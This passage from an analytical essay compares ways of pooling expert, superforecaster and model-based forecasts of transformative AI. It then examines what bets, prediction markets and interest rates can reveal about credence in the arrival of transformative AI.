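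This also removes an earlier objection to the median. When A, B and C gave probabilities for three separate periods, the medians added up to only 68%. If they instead give the probability of arrival by the end of 2035 and by the end of 2050, the medians are 20% and 70%. Subtracting gives 20%, 50% and 30% for the three periods, which add up to 100%. However, these are just B's probabilities, and the result would be the same if C were certain of arrival by 2035.

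### Two questions for AI researchers

Researchers who responded to the 2023 survey were asked when two milestones would be feasible, regardless of whether people would adopt the technology. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when machines can do the same for every occupation. The researchers' pooled dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks.

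The survey also asked each question in two ways. Half the respondents gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave the probability for each of three fixed dates. The table shows how long the median respondent expected to wait.

| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, every task | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% chance, every task | 20 years | 40 years |
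| 10% chance, every occupation | 40 years | 50 years |
| 50% chance, every occupation | 70 years | More than 50 years |

Asking respondents for probabilities rather than a year doubled the forecast wait for machines that can do every task. Among respondents who named a year, asking about occupations instead of tasks more than tripled the forecast wait for a 50% chance. No pooling rule can correct these differences, because each respondent saw only one version of the question and the differences were already in the answers being combined.

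The choice between the average and the median matters less, but it still makes a considerable difference. These are the pooled probabilities from respondents who answered for fixed dates.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| Every task, within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| Every task, within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| Every occupation, within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
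| Every occupation, within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| Every occupation, within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

At 20 years, switching from the average to the median changes the forecast by about 5 points for tasks and 10 for occupations. Switching from tasks to occupations changes it by 22 points under the average and 28 under the median. Adamczewski finds that the median starts below the average and later overtakes it. For early dates, most respondents think arrival is very unlikely, and the few who think it likely pull up the average. For much later dates, most are nearly certain of arrival, and the few who still doubt it pull the average down. For occupations, the forecasts for 2080 fall into two groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%.

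Adamczewski wanted to try the logarithmic pool but couldn't apply it directly, because in almost every year many respondents' curves were at or very near 0% or 100%. When he capped the forecasts, the logarithmic pool came close to the linear pool only with caps of about 10% and 90%. Using the linear pool on these data is therefore roughly like treating no respondent as more than 90% sure. He considers this cap extreme for a survey that asked half its respondents when they would be 90% sure.

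His own summary gives the answers about tasks and occupations equal weight and takes the median. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and chose it because it gives the same result in both directions. He is more confident about reporting the spread. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

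He combines the two questions because he thinks readers remember only one number and pick the one they like. Of seven recent articles that cited either result, six reported only the date for tasks. But the combined date makes sense only if respondents understood the questions as versions of the same question. 80,000 Hours suggests that some may have pictured a world where AI is better at everything and people still work as priests. In that case, 2073 is a compromise between forecasts of two different events.

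### Pooling the same forecasts by two rules

Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with very good records on shorter-term questions, published eight members' individual forecasts of when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test. In this version, judges try hard to tell the AI apart from able people who can consult experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest forecast | 20% and 40% | 44% and 75% | 67% and 93% |
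| Linear pool | 30.5% | 62.5% | 80.8% |
| Logarithmic pool | 30.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% |
| Median | 30.5% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

The linear and logarithmic pools never differ by more than two percentage points. A few months earlier, Samotsvety had given 73% for a similar question about 2100, so further thought and recent events had changed the forecast several times as much as the choice of pool does.

The forecasters also gave the dates by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The average of their 50% dates is 2041, and the median is 2038. The average 90% date, 2164, is less trustworthy because it leaves out two forecasters who thought a catastrophe might come first and so put the chance of AGI ever arriving at only 80% to 90%. Leaving them out makes the group look more confident than it is. If we count their 90% dates as later than everyone else's, the median 90%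 date moves from 2160 to 2225.

A commenter on the post *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) suggests taking a geometric mean of the dates, arguing that a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Samotsvety's table includes a geometric mean of the calendar years, which measures each wait from the year 0 and so gives almost the same dates as the ordinary average. If the waits are measured from 2023 instead, their geometric mean is about 17 years for a 50% chance and 120 years for a 90% chance, which puts the dates at 2040 and 2143.

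Another commenter fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before pooling the odds. This raised the pooled probability of AGI by 2100 from 82.5% to 89%, a bigger change than switching pooling methods makes. The curves are from the gamma family, so they all eventually rise to 100% and cannot represent a forecaster who thinks AGI may never come.

### Models and judgements

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used these fitted Samotsvety figures in a review of ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from people's overall judgement. Eight Epoch staff members weighted the forecasts in each set by how much they trusted them, and Epoch averaged the weights.

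The highest-rated model was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which gave a 47% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2050. It uses the computation in brains and in evolution to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take, then predicts when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" was rated second and gave an 11% chance by the same date. It treats AI research as a long series of attempts that have failed so far and uses little other information.

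Epoch pooled the models linearly and the judgements logarithmically. The table applies both rules to each set, using Epoch's listed probabilities and average weights.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 6.3% | 28.9% | 51.1% |
| Models, logarithmic pool | 5.8% | 24.2% | 51.0% |
| Judgements, linear pool | 24.3% | 57.2% | 85.1% |
| Judgements, logarithmic pool | 23.6% | 57.3% | 87.7% |

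Epoch's own results differ from these by up to about three points because it pooled fitted curves. The pooling rule makes the largest difference, just under 5 points, for the models in 2050. Epoch warns that the combined date for the models depends on the weights and even more on the pooling method, but at these three dates the weights matter more. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight, and another gave it 14%. The linear pool for 2050 is 41% with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. The method may matter more for very late dates, to which some of the models assign most of their probability.

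Epoch's reason for pooling the models linearly is that each starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is true, the rules of probability give

P(arrival) = P(model 1 is right) × P(arrival if model 1 is right) + … + P(model 5 is right) × P(arrival if model 5 is right),

which is a linear pool with the weights as probabilities. For people who have already considered everything they know, Epoch follows the forecasting research that favours averaging the log odds.

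This is one of the few clear arguments for matching the pool to the source, but the five models are not true rivals. One estimates when engineers could simulate a whole human brain, which would be one way to build transformative AI but not a necessary one, so its estimate and another model's AI forecast could both be exactly right. Davidson's model is closer to a starting point than a rival theory, since it deliberately leaves out most of what we know about recent progress. Someone who finds Cotra's evidence persuasive should use it to update Davidson's 11% rather than average the two forecasts.

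### Definitions and the choice of experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It included several questions about advanced AI. Hadshar and the institute compare the answers with those from a survey taken by the participants soon after the tournament. The first two rows below come from the tournament and the last two from the survey.

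| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 |
| One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and learning a video game | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much as that would | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output in some year is at least 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

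The superforecasters thought a system would probably pass the four tests by 2060, but gave only a 3.8% chance of explosive economic growth by 2070. Most of this gap of more than 46 points must come from how transformative AI is defined, and from the superforecasters' view that very capable AI could exist for years without transforming the economy, because no plausible selection of respondents would explain a gap that large. Some of it may still come from who answered. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters gave dates for the tests, while 78 took part in the survey, which had no prizes for accuracy and no discussion.

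The choice of experts also matters. On the Bostrom question, superforecasters and experts were 25 points apart for 2050. 80,000 Hours compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving. These range from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the superforecasters. Part of that gap comes from timing, since the company leaders were speaking in January 2025 and the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. The leaders also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

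Readers can also misunderstand what forecasters were asked to estimate. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presents the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026. A commenter on it objected to a reported "28% chance" of slow AI progress. The panel had been asked how likely the slow scenario was to match reality best among three options, and the best match could still be inaccurate. The institute agreed to correct the report.

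A panel that wants to forecast transformative AI should agree on a definition before it debates how to average its forecasts. If A means a jump in economic growth and C means a system that passes certain tests, their 2% and 80% might be compatible, and neither average, 34% or 21.5%, would be the probability of a clearly defined event.

### Forecasters who read one another

Whether to extremize these pools depends on how much separate evidence the forecasters have. Many of them have clearly read one another. In the 2022 tournament, where each team summarized its reasoning, one team cited Cotra's revised forecast, Metaculus, the survey of AI researchers and the forecast of Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI. The team also suggested deferring somewhat to people who had studied the question for a long time. Karnofsky had himself drawn on expert surveys and the models of Cotra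 and Davidson.

Epoch's list of judgements has the same problem. It includes Karnofsky's forecast and one by Cotra, which she reached by revising the inputs to her own model. Some Samotsvety members also gave substantial weight to Davidson's model. Pooling these judgements with the models would count Cotra's and Davidson's work several times.

Samotsvety's eight forecasters met to discuss their predictions, and most of them had read the same long report on the risks of AI, so their evidence clearly wasn't independent. Multiplying their odds as if it were gives absurd results. If all eight had started from a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, Dietrich's formula would turn their forecasts of 20% to 40% into 0.1%. If they had started from the 6% in Davidson's model, it would give more than 99.99%.

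The forecasts of late 2026 also share evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The members of the AI Futures Project cite this report as the biggest reason for their new forecasts. Eli Lifland's median date for automated AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi describes several other people who revised their forecasts in response to the report, and puts the chance of automated AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that many of these people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what the AI companies were already saying.

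A reader who sees five forecasts move in the same week because of one report may count it five times, as multiplicative pooling would.

People outside these groups also use their forecasts as reference points. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. It bases this partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and it praises the AI Futures Project's models. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier post by the project, at first placed their views between those of two project members, but on closer inspection mostly agreed with one of them about automated coding. Some of the groups also work together. The AI Futures Project and Epoch helped to write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and Lifland has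 contributed to both Samotsvety's forecasts and the project's.

The forecasts do not all rest on the same evidence. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods to one that relied on METR's task lengths. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and the other uses revenue. Programmers' productivity and revenue are partly independent of METR's tests, so agreement among the three methods is stronger evidence than agreement among three people who have studied the same chart.

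Forecasters who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that well-known predictions of very rapid progress often extrapolate METR's data on task length. Using records of real work at OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the extrapolations imply. If he is right, the forecasters who rely on those extrapolations all predict transformative AI too early, and averaging their forecasts doesn't correct the error.

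Todd's comparison of forecasts with events suggests that forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it scored 94% by September. The company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd says he erred because he split the difference between an older trend and a faster recent one, and other forecasters could easily have done the same.

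Extremizing cannot correct an error of this kind, because it never moves the date at which the pool reaches 50%. Applying the tournament factor of 1.5 to Samotsvety's logarithmic pool changes its probability of AGI from 30% to 22% by 2030, from 63% to 69% by 2050, and from 82.5% to 91% by 2100. If the whole group's median date is too late, extremizing makes the group more confident in that date.

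The default factor for these forecasts should therefore be close to 1. A larger factor would be justified if the forecasters had different information, but most of the available evidence suggests that they have been reading the same sources. Whether to move the pooled date earlier is a separate decision. Todd's results are a reason to do so, but they come from forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, and the same forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

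## Betting on the arrival of transformative AI

Someone who thinks the pooled dates are too late could offer to bet on an earlier date. The price of such a bet is hard to interpret, because transformative AI would probably change what money is worth to the bettors.

### What a pound is worth afterwards

Suppose someone has a credence of 40% that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035. They expect to be much richer if it does, so an extra pound would then be worth half as much to them as it would otherwise. They buy a ticket that pays £1 if the AI arrives, and both sides settle up at the end of 2035. If the price is q pounds, the buyer has a 40% chance of gaining 1 − q pounds at half their usual value and a 60% chance of losing q pounds at full value. The bet is fair when

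0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.6 × q,

which gives a price of 25p. In general, if a pound is worth v times as much after the AI arrives, the odds implied by the price are v times the odds implied by the credence.

| Value of a pound if it arrives (v) | Fair price for a credence of 40% | Credence behind a price of 25p |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 14p | 57% |
| 1/2 | 25p | 40% |
| 1 | 40p | 25% |
| 2 | 57p | 14% |

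De Finetti's small stakes don't solve this problem, because the AI's arrival changes the bettor's wealth however small the bet is.

Money could also matter more after transformative AI arrives. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), an AI-written paper, models investors who fear that AI will displace their consumption and pay extra for AI shares as insurance. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of the automated labour will depend on its wealth when the technology is invented, which would make a pound held at that moment unusually valuable.

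Differences in how panel members value money after transformative AI arrives affect the argument for agreeing on a price. Suppose two members both have a credence of 40% that it will arrive but, compared with a pound without arrival, a pound after it is worth half as much to the first and twice as much to the second. They will bet at 25p and 57p on a ticket that pays £1 if it arrives. A bookmaker can take almost £32 from them by buying a £100 ticket from the first and selling it to the second, although they agree on the probability. Two other members with credences of 14% and 57% might both bet at 25p.

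### Delay, default and extinction

Most sellers want their money in advance. If the buyer could earn 2% a year above inflation, 25p at the end of 2035 is worth about 21p now. If the buyer also sees a 20% chance that the seller won't pay after the AI arrives, perhaps because the exchange has collapsed, the most they should pay today falls to about 17p, even though their credence is still 40%.

Suppose the 40% consists of a 30% chance that the AI arrives and people survive, and a 10% chance that it arrives and kills everyone before the bet is settled, in which case nobody can collect. The bettor then need only weigh the 30% against the 60% chance that it doesn't arrive, so the fair price is one third of a pound, even if money keeps its value for survivors. Someone certain that transformative AI would kill everyone would pay nothing for the ticket, even with a 99% credence that it will arrive.

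Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive the general rule that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about outcomes in which money still has value. They point out that unlimited abundance would have the same effect on prices as extinction, since nobody would need money in such a world.

### Paying the pessimist first

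One way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist in advance. Caplan (2017) announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan, an economist, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

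The bet works like a 13-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, with no repayment if the world ends. If his money would otherwise earn nothing after inflation, he can expect to gain if he thinks the world has more than a 50% chance of ending by the deadline. If he could earn 2% after inflation, the threshold falls to 35%, and if he could earn more than 5.5%, he would profit even if he thought the world was safe. We therefore can't infer much about his credence from his acceptance unless we know what else he could do with the money. A pessimist also benefits from the advance only if they spend it before the world ends, and they must then find the repayment elsewhere if the world survives.

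In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms, with $250 in advance and $500 due in 2030. Vasco Grilo describes a larger bet with Colbourn in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs owe a payment in return if they are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, while Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. When two people disagree this much, almost any terms suit both, so the terms are weak evidence of what either believes.

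All three bets are about extinction, so Yudkowsky and Colbourn would still have to pay if AI transformed the economy without killing anyone. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky is closer to a bet on transformative AI. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. World output reaching at least four times an earlier level would qualify. If Karnofsky's own income also quadrupled, and doubling his money were always equally good to him, each dollar of the prize would be worth a quarter as much to him. A 40% credence in that outcome would then justify paying only 14 cents per dollar of the prize. In an economic collapse, the same prize would be worth more than usual. The bet also depends on Caplan's honesty, because he decides whether the conditions have plausibly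 been met.

### An offer that people declined

Grilo also publicly offered a bet to people who expect superintelligent AI soon. Grilo would pay $10,000 at January 2025 prices if a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the other person would pay Grilo the same amount in January 2029. These are even odds, so anyone with a credence above 50% should accept if a dollar is worth the same to them either way. If a dollar is worth half as much to them after superintelligence, they need a credence above two-thirds.

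One person replied that many people with short timelines also expect superintelligence to go badly, which makes a payment afterwards nearly worthless. This person suggested that Grilo pay $10,000 immediately and get it back with a bonus in 2029 if the AI had not arrived. The respondent would refuse to pay a bonus of $10,000 but would start to consider one of $5,000. Ignoring interest, the respondent would break even with a 50% credence in the AI arriving by then for the larger bonus, and 33% for the smaller.

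Others thought donations to AI safety would do more good now than in 2029. Grilo answered that donors should already be spreading their money so that it does equal good in every year. Another objection was that the Metaculus question might never resolve clearly, because it also depended on a vague definition of an earlier milestone. Grilo answered that no money would change hands if it resolved ambiguously.

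To allow for the risk of not being paid, Grilo suggested a later deadline. With a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid after winning, the other person would expect to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. But if a dollar is also worth half as much after superintelligence, they would expect to lose 16%. Grilo suspected that people declined because they didn't really believe in short timelines. That may be true of some, but people who sincerely believed in them also had good reasons to decline.

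### Contracts on announcements

Prediction markets avoid some of these problems by basing payouts on what companies announce. A contract on the exchange Kalshi, shown on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. In the spring of 2026, the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A similar contract on Polymarket pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. By June, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000 on it, according to Struct, which tracks the market.

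Tickets on an announcement are easier to price than tickets on transformative AI, because an announcement need not change the value of money, but they are bets on a different event. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He also said "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left others to judge. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as an announcement.

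Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* compares Brockman's personal judgement with two older tests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly required systems able to generate $100 billion in profit. Until the companies changed the contract in April 2026, reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare it. Removing that reason could have moved the price of a ticket that pays when OpenAI announces AGI, even if nobody's forecast of AI's abilities changed.

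The wait for payment also distorts these prices. On an exchange that pays no interest, a trader who wants to earn 5% a year will pay at most 86 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1 in three years. The price of the opposite ticket could therefore stay at 14 cents even if everyone thought it worthless. Traders also seem to prefer bets that settle sooner. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, more than a hundred times the volume of the Polymarket contract on AGI.

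### What interest rates might reveal

People who expect money to be worth less after transformative AI arrives should also be less willing to save. For example, a bond might pay £1 at the end of 2035 whether or not the AI arrives. The bettor with a credence of 40% values a pound after arrival at half the usual amount, so to them the bond is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6, or 80%, of what it would be if the AI were impossible. They will buy it only at a 20% discount, which adds about 2.5 percentage points a year to its interest rate over nine years.

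Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this effect to infer what financial markets expect. Their starting point is the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the risk of death, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. A higher risk of extinction raises ρ, so it also raises the interest rate.

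Chow and colleagues then built a model with a yearly chance of transformative AI of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. If the AI arrived, it had a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raised growth to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. A 50% chance of arrival by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the rate. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that markets put very little weight on arrival within ten years.

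They suggest that people who disagree should borrow at these low rates or bet that rates will rise. If rates rose by three points, a fund of long-term bonds could lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. But that bet pays only if investors change their minds before the AI arrives. Borrowing doesn't depend on this. Someone who expects extinction can take out an ordinary loan, which works like Yudkowsky's bet, possibly at a lower rate than 5.5%.

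The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds evidence from inflation-linked bonds and surveys that expectations of higher growth raise long-term real interest rates. However, this evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, and transformative AI might distribute its gains very differently. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, so its effect on interest rates is unclear.

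Fear of poverty can cancel the effect. Suppose the bond buyer also sees a 5% chance that the economy collapses without transformative AI, which would make a pound worth five times as much. The bond's value is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1, so the discount disappears even though the credence in transformative AI is still 40%. Chow and colleagues tested a milder case, a 20% chance of permanent stagnation by 2053, and still found a rise of 2.1 points. The result depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, because the value of an extra pound can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero.

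Two models by Caleb Maresca show how much predicted interest rates depend on the assumptions. In the 2025 model, competition for wealth before transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Rates can also rise for less dramatic reasons. For example, businesses may need more capital to take advantage of AI, a possibility Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) discuss.

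Andrews and Farboodi studied bond markets around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth in consumption by 0.049 points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that rates should have risen if investors took the releases as signs that transformative AI was closer.

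Andrews and Farboodi mention another explanation, that AI might enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that rates moved in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, so the total effect may be smaller.

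In principle, we could infer our bettor's credence by comparing a ticket with a bond. They value a ticket against arrival at 60% of what the bond would be worth if transformative AI were impossible, because their credence that it won't arrive is 60%. But nobody can observe what interest rates would be if transformative AI were impossible. In Chow and colleagues' model, that rate is 2.8%, well above the 1.6% they observed. Low rates are some evidence against a widespread belief in imminent, evenly shared abundance, but we can't derive a betting quotient for transformative AI from them.

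### Earlier milestones and scoring rules

The value of money matters less if a bet ends before transformative AI arrives. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money market, follows a bet of this kind. Matthew and Tamay, who expect slower progress, win if at most one of the listed milestones happens by the end of 2029.

A panel still has to connect the milestone to transformative AI. Suppose A, B and C agree to trade tickets on some milestone in 2028 at 50p, and they give transformative AI by 2035 a 60% chance if the milestone happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their forecast is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%. The milestone bet tests only the 50% chance of the milestone. Bets on the other two numbers would be bets on transformative AI, with the same problems as before. But if the members disagree mainly about the next few years, a short-term bet would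 test much of their disagreement.

Paying the experts by a proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. If an expert receives a fixed sum minus the quadratic penalty at the end of 2035, and money is worth half as much after the AI arrives, the expert should choose the report x that minimises

0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.6 × x².

The expert's best report is 25%, which is also the fair price of the ticket. Doubling the payment after arrival would give this expert a reason to report honestly, but it would encourage anyone for whom money keeps its value to exaggerate. The organiser could instead pay in 2028, based on how close each report is to the panel's forecast then. Money would probably still have its usual value, but the experts would be predicting their colleagues' opinions. An unpaid score avoids both problems if the experts care about their records, although they would have to wait until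 2035 for the result.

### A quotient without a bet

The panel could also agree on a quotient without staking any money. Its members would consider what price they would accept for a small bet if both sides were certain to pay and a pound was worth the same whether or not transformative AI arrived. Under those conditions, a credence of 40% gives a quotient of 40%.

Transformative AI is by definition a huge economic change, so a bet on its arrival would pay out under strange conditions. The members could imagine a different prize that would keep its value in a much richer world, such as an extra year of healthy life for a stranger. Even that prize would have no value if everyone were dead, so the members must also imagine that someone survives to benefit.

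This imaginary bet is also circular, because A can work out a fair price for it only by first deciding how likely transformative AI is. De Finetti wanted bets to measure a person's credence, and an imaginary bet can't do that. The problem is less serious for Rowbottom's account, because the members create the group's number by agreeing on it, so nobody has to discover it by watching the group bet.

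The hypothetical quotient therefore still means a betting price, and if the panel's prices would allow a sure loss, they are inconsistent even if nobody trades. But the original argument for agreeing on a price was that A and C would otherwise lose shared money, and they can't lose money on imaginary bets. Their reason to agree has to come from real decisions, such as whether to recommend the £30 million preparations.

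For that decision, a hypothetical quotient is more useful than a real one, because the government needs to know the 40% probability separately from the value of a pound, and a real betting price of 25p combines the two. If the £100 million in savings would go to people whom AI has made rich, for whom a pound is worth half as much, the expected value of the savings is 0.4 × 0.5 × £100 million, or £20 million, and the government should keep its money. If the savings would go to people whom AI has put out of work, for whom a pound is worth twice as much, the expected value is £80 million.
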